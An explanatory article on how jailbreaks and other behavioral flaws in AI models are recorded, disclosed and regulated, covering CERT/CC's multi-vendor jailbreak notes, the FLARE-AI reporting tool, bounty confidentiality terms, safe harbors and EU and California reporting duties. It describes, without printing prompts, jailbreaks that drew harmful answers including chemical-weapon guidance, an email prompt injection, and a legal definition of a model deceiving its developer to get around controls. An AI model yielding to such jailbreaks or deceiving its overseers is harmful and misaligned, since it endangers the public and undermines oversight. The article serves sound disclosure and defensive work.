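Incident databases help people study failures that have happened in practice, at least those the news has covered. The email report would not appear in one, because the researcher used a test mailbox and nobody was hurt.

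Kian and Ferguson (2025) of RAND, a US research organization, presented *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities* at a 2025 conference on vulnerability management. They compared flaws in models with what CVE, CWE and CVSS can represent, and described two newer frameworks for disclosing those flaws. The talk surveys the options but doesn't provide another list to search.

### What a workable record would contain

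A useful record for Model A would replace the claim that a version is fixed with the result of a test. It might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and setup | Model A on the developer's website, standard system prompt, no tools |
| Technique | Role-play over several messages, with the technique's name in a shared catalogue |
| Test set | 30 harmful questions and 30 similar harmless ones, each tried 10 times |
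| March 12 | Harmful answers in 180 of 300 tries, harmless questions blocked in 3 of 300 |
| March 21, after a classifier update | Harmful answers in 2 of 300 tries, harmless questions blocked in 9 of 300 |
| How the answers were judged | Two specialists read each one |
| Valid until | The next change to the model, system prompt or classifier |

A customer can see that the update helped a lot, that it made the chatbot slightly more restrictive, and that the jailbreak still sometimes works. For an agent, the setup would also have to list its tools and permissions. Reporting forms such as FLARE-AI already collect some of these details.

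Much of this could go into a CVE record today. The rules allow dates and free text, and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* recommends noting the configurations in which an attack works. The pilot is for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software, and the CVE Program asks them for reproducible evidence and ranges of affected versions. For behavioral flaws, the nearest equivalent to reproducible evidence would be a success rate with the number of tries.

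The developer could write one record for each technique that a single fix addresses, rather than one for every prompt. This matches the CVE Program's preference for assigning separate identifiers only when flaws can be fixed independently. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should also update a published record when important information changes. If the developer stops rerunning the test, readers will at least see how old the last result is.

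Publishing the test questions and prompts would give attackers a working jailbreak. The developer could instead keep them private, give a copy to an outside tester, and publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash changes if anyone edits the file. When the developer reports a better result for the next version, the tester can use the hash to check that the test is unchanged and run it again.

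## Who is told about a flaw, and who may publish it?

A public record of a behavioral flaw is useful only if the report reaches everyone affected and somebody is free to publish it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* says that researchers usually either email the developer privately or post the flaw on social media. The email reaches only one company, although a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Posting the flaw alerts other developers, but it alerts attackers at the same time.

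### Two jailbreaks that worked on many products

*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), by CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, describes two techniques that worked on different companies' products with almost the same wording. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of those eight.

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X on April 8. It published its note on April 25, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. A coordinator that learns late about another affected product has to either give that product's maker less time or delay publication.

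Six of the seven companies listed gave CERT/CC no statement. The seventh, DeepSeek, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that its model had made up the system prompt shown in the example. CERT/CC also reports in the note that various vendors gave statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with a list that shows only one statement, and readers can't tell from the note which products are now safer.

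Still, the note gave the public a reference with a date, without printing the full prompts. It has a CERT/CC number but no CVE identifier, so CERT/CC could warn people without anyone first deciding whether a jailbreak belongs on the CVE list.

David Kuszmar, who found one of the two techniques, had previously reported a ChatGPT jailbreak to CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes that jailbreak. According to SC Media, Kuszmar discovered it in November 2024 and went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

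### One report for many recipients

Most researchers don't have a coordinator in mind when they find a flaw. Longpre and colleagues, who presented FLARE-AI at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that many AI researchers didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more didn't know about CERT/CC.

People who do know the channels have a lot of forms to fill in. Forms in the 12 reporting systems surveyed range from 7 fields (OpenAI's on Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS). OpenAI's form requires four answers, and CISA's requires at least 18. Only three systems accept anonymous reports. Eight have some process for sharing reports with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting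 one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

FLARE-AI is meant to replace that day with one form. Its designers consulted security researchers, some of whom tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. People who send reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. The designers settled on six required answers and a longer optional path of up to 30 fields.

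The routing works in four steps:

1. The reporter names the affected model and answers the opening questions about harm and bad intent.
2. FLARE-AI selects likely recipients, such as the model's developer, a coordinator like CERT/CC and an incident database.
3. The reporter adds or removes recipients.
4. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and sends it through their programming interfaces or by email.

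By default FLARE-AI doesn't store the report, so a reporter can also download it and send it by hand. Not storing reports avoids building up a collection of unfixed attacks that someone could steal, but it also makes duplicates hard to detect. Security researchers warned the designers that near-identical reports could flood recipients, and suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Each recipient may have to do this matching itself.

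FLARE-AI can only suggest developers based on what the reporter enters. If the reporter has tried a jailbreak only on Claude, someone still has to test it on other models, such as Gemini, to learn whether it works there.

### What CERT/CC does with a report

CERT/CC can take on some of that work. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a FLARE-AI report can go into VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. Staff from CERT/CC and a related AI incident team review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on those developers' products. They can also issue a CVE identifier or publish a note like the one on the two jailbreaks.

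Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI incident team and advised the FLARE-AI project, says reporters usually spot a problem in one system and don't check whether other vendors' systems have it too. CERT/CC is well placed to check, but it can't make a developer fix anything or even answer, as the six missing statements show.

When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For other organizations, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. A reporter who ticks a developer's name should therefore check that the developer received the report.

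The government's reporting process has since changed too. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that CISA would launch a separate system, VINCE-NT, on September 17 and require it for all reports to CISA after November 17. CERT/CC is keeping the older VINCE, which FLARE-AI was built to reach. A report to CERT/CC may therefore no longer be enough for someone who wants CISA to act on a flaw.

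### Confidentiality agreements with no end date

A report can also stay with one company because the researcher has promised not to tell anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the agreements that researchers sign to join the private bounties for biological jailbreaks.

Under Anthropic's terms, participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", and they may not reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or who else takes part. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. OpenAI's terms for its GPT-5.5 program covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and applicants to OpenAI's continuing program must also sign an agreement.

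A researcher in Anthropic's program may find a jailbreak that also works on GPT and Gemini. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't think the program's terms clearly allow the researcher to tell OpenAI or Google, so those companies may not learn about the jailbreak unless Anthropic tells them. They say that in older forms of coordinated disclosure, researchers kept quiet for a few months but could still warn other affected companies privately.

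The secrecy also makes disputes harder to settle, because a researcher whose finding is rejected under an unpublished rubric can't show the finding to an outside expert. Users of the forum Hacker News raised this objection when OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 program. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask".

Researchers outside the bounty programs may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave found that Google's feedback buttons let users report a single bad answer but had no place to describe a method, and gave no acknowledgment.

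They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Having too few people to answer reports would produce the same silence, and they don't claim to know which explanation applies to xAI.

One of their criticisms is slightly overstated. They write that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty has nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak, but in January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for such reports, and the May rules of Anthropic's code bounty give an email address for jailbreaks. Having an address may not help much, as Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows.

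### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak quiet for a while. Once it is published, anyone with an account can paste it in, and it works on every copy of the model until the developer changes something. A newly published code flaw is often harder to use, because an attacker has to write an exploit and find a machine that nobody has updated. A published prompt injection is worse for ordinary users than a jailbreak, because an attacker can send it to all of them on the same day.

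The danger can remain after the first fix, because attackers may adapt a blocked prompt or try it on another company's model, and nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this concern by giving a higher score to a jailbreak that is already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe, citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

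But these reasons support withholding the prompt much more than withholding everything. Users of ordinary software need time to install a patch, and when Anthropic finds flaws in other organizations' software, it generally waits 30 days after the patch before publishing full technical details. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, so that reason for waiting doesn't apply. The risk of variants may justify keeping the exact wording secret for years, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't reveal that a jailbreak existed, which products it affected and how long the fix took.

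Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction for people who find flaws. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of conventional vulnerabilities and of the most serious weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. It puts most other problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. A chatbot's tendency to flatter users, for example, gives an attacker little to exploit, and the public has no reason to wait months to hear about it. For advance notice, Transluce also requires that a specific technical fix exist and be feasible. This makes sense, because a delay protects nobody if the developer can't use the time.

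### Anthropic's cyber channel compared

Anthropic lets people share cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 much more openly. It opened a channel for reporting them after the US government restricted the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other vendors.

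| Channel | Who can report | Publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Not clearly allowed |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers all findings | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | After coordinating the timing | Allowed |
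| Anthropic, code flaws | Researchers on HackerOne | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Allowed for similar flaws |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal | Anyone who passes an identity check | A general account after a fix or a set period | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programs better than the severity of the risk does. Anthropic needed to show the government that it could handle cyber reports. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference too. If a jailbroken model reveals a software vulnerability, someone can patch the software, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in a few weeks. That would justify stricter rules about harmful answers in biology, but hardly a ban on mentioning a jailbreak that no longer works.

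Even the more open terms leave the company with a lot of control. In its code bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing until it confirms in writing. The policy refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines and sets no date of its own after which they may publish without that confirmation.

### Limited embargoes and a clearinghouse

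Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix, or after a reasonable period if no fix arrives. They could also report the problem to governments and to any other developer whose model has it. Companies could adopt these terms immediately because they require no new organization.

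The separate organization they want to grade reports in the longer term would be a clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, verify senders' identities, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with an end date. It could also hold shared examples for training classifiers, so that five companies wouldn't each have to collect their own. Afterward it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers support, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

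Longpre and Appel had proposed a similar body in 2025, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standardized reports to everyone affected. CERT/CC already does much of this for software and has started doing it for AI, so the quickest way to build a clearinghouse may be to give CERT/CC more staff and get developers to commit to answering it.

A shared embargo is difficult when companies work at different speeds. Suppose a jailbreak affects models from five developers, and four block it within two weeks while the fifth never replies. Publishing after 60 days exposes the fifth company's model to misuse, but waiting for that company lets it delay publication indefinitely. The least bad answer seems to be publishing a general description on a fixed date, without the jailbreak prompt, which is roughly what CERT/CC did in April 2025.

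A clearinghouse would also hold many unfixed jailbreaks in one place, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge for any centralized system. If developers pay for it, they may gain influence over the grades. Having each company contribute a fixed amount, regardless of its number of reports, would at least avoid rewarding the clearinghouse for finding less.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, privately warn one another about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to share jailbreaks and mitigations routinely, and to publish how much they use the agreement. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether, or how quickly, a jailbreak reported to Anthropic reaches OpenAI. The agreement also doesn't help developers that haven't joined, or the many businesses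 that build products on these models.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if they broke a rule to find it. Testing whether a model will help with a weapon requires asking it to, which developers' usage policies forbid. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy, lists three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: the lack of a reporting culture, limited channels for disclosure, and the absence of legal protection. The paper's main remedy, borrowed from software security, is a safe harbor, in which companies promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith. Longpre and Appel note that the paper includes legal language that developers can adopt.

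In the United States, the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges under the act for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether that policy protects someone who studies a model's harmful answers without accessing anyone else's data. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can use to authorize such testing. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover AI safety research and other work on unintended behavior.

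A safe harbor protects a researcher only from the company that offers it. Under its code bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the program's policy, but it alone decides who acted in good faith. Jailbreaks are outside the program's scope, so someone who emails one to the address in the policy can't be sure that the promise applies. Anthropic also doesn't mention account suspensions in the promise, and a researcher who loses access to a model can't finish the work.

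New state laws may not help security researchers. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns to protect them, reviewed ten frontier AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbor in any of them for security research done with AI. The bills regulate developers, and one in Michigan would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A developer that takes this duty seriously may start to block or flag researchers whose requests look like an attacker's.

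### What developers must report by law

Recent laws in Europe and California require companies to report some failures to the authorities. Most of these duties begin when someone exploits a flaw or suffers harm, so a researcher's private report usually doesn't trigger them.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning within 24 hours |
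| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | National authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |

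The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering behavioral flaws. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a Disclose.io newsletter, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days. For vulnerabilities, the 14 days start when a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For AI, a classifier that blocks most attempts to exploit a flaw could count as a mitigating measure, even if nobody can remove the flaw itself.

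The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and doesn't require a faulty line of code. The flaw in the hypothetical email report could meet that definition. But the duty to report begins only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The researcher used a test mailbox, so the developer could fix the assistant without telling anyone. If a criminal later sent the same message to real customers and the developer found out, the reporting deadline would start running, and the developer would also have to inform the affected users.

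Jailbreaks fit less well, because someone who gets a chatbot to write ransomware has used their own account on a service that was open to them. A lawyer could argue either that they exploited the developer's system without permission, since the terms forbid it, or that nobody broke into anything. The act also covers products and the remote services they depend on, but generally not standalone websites, so the same jailbreak might count in a developer's phone app but not in the browser.

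More duties under the act start in December 2027. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and will have to publish information about vulnerabilities after releasing a security update. A company that finds a flaw in a component will have to tell the component's maker, so an app developer could be required to pass a report on to the model's developer. No comparable rule requires one model developer to warn another.

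The EU AI Act's reporting duty depends on harm. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A universal jailbreak that nobody has misused does not meet this definition. An actual leak of private mail might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, because EU law protects personal data.

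California's SB 53 sets a higher bar for what developers must report. Its critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law describes in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer must report this behavioral flaw before anyone is hurt, but an outside researcher is unlikely to find it. The law requires the state to accept reports from the public, but its whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of the developers.

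FLARE-AI doesn't fulfill these duties for a company. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a coordination tool and note that it doesn't format reports for particular regulators.

The US executive order of June 2, 2026 also called for a clearinghouse, but apparently for a different problem. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes a program that began in July to share and patch software flaws that AI discovers. In those cases the AI works well and the flaw is in somebody else's code. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though they said it could help organizations decide what to patch first. Someone with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models would still do better to report it to CERT/CC first.
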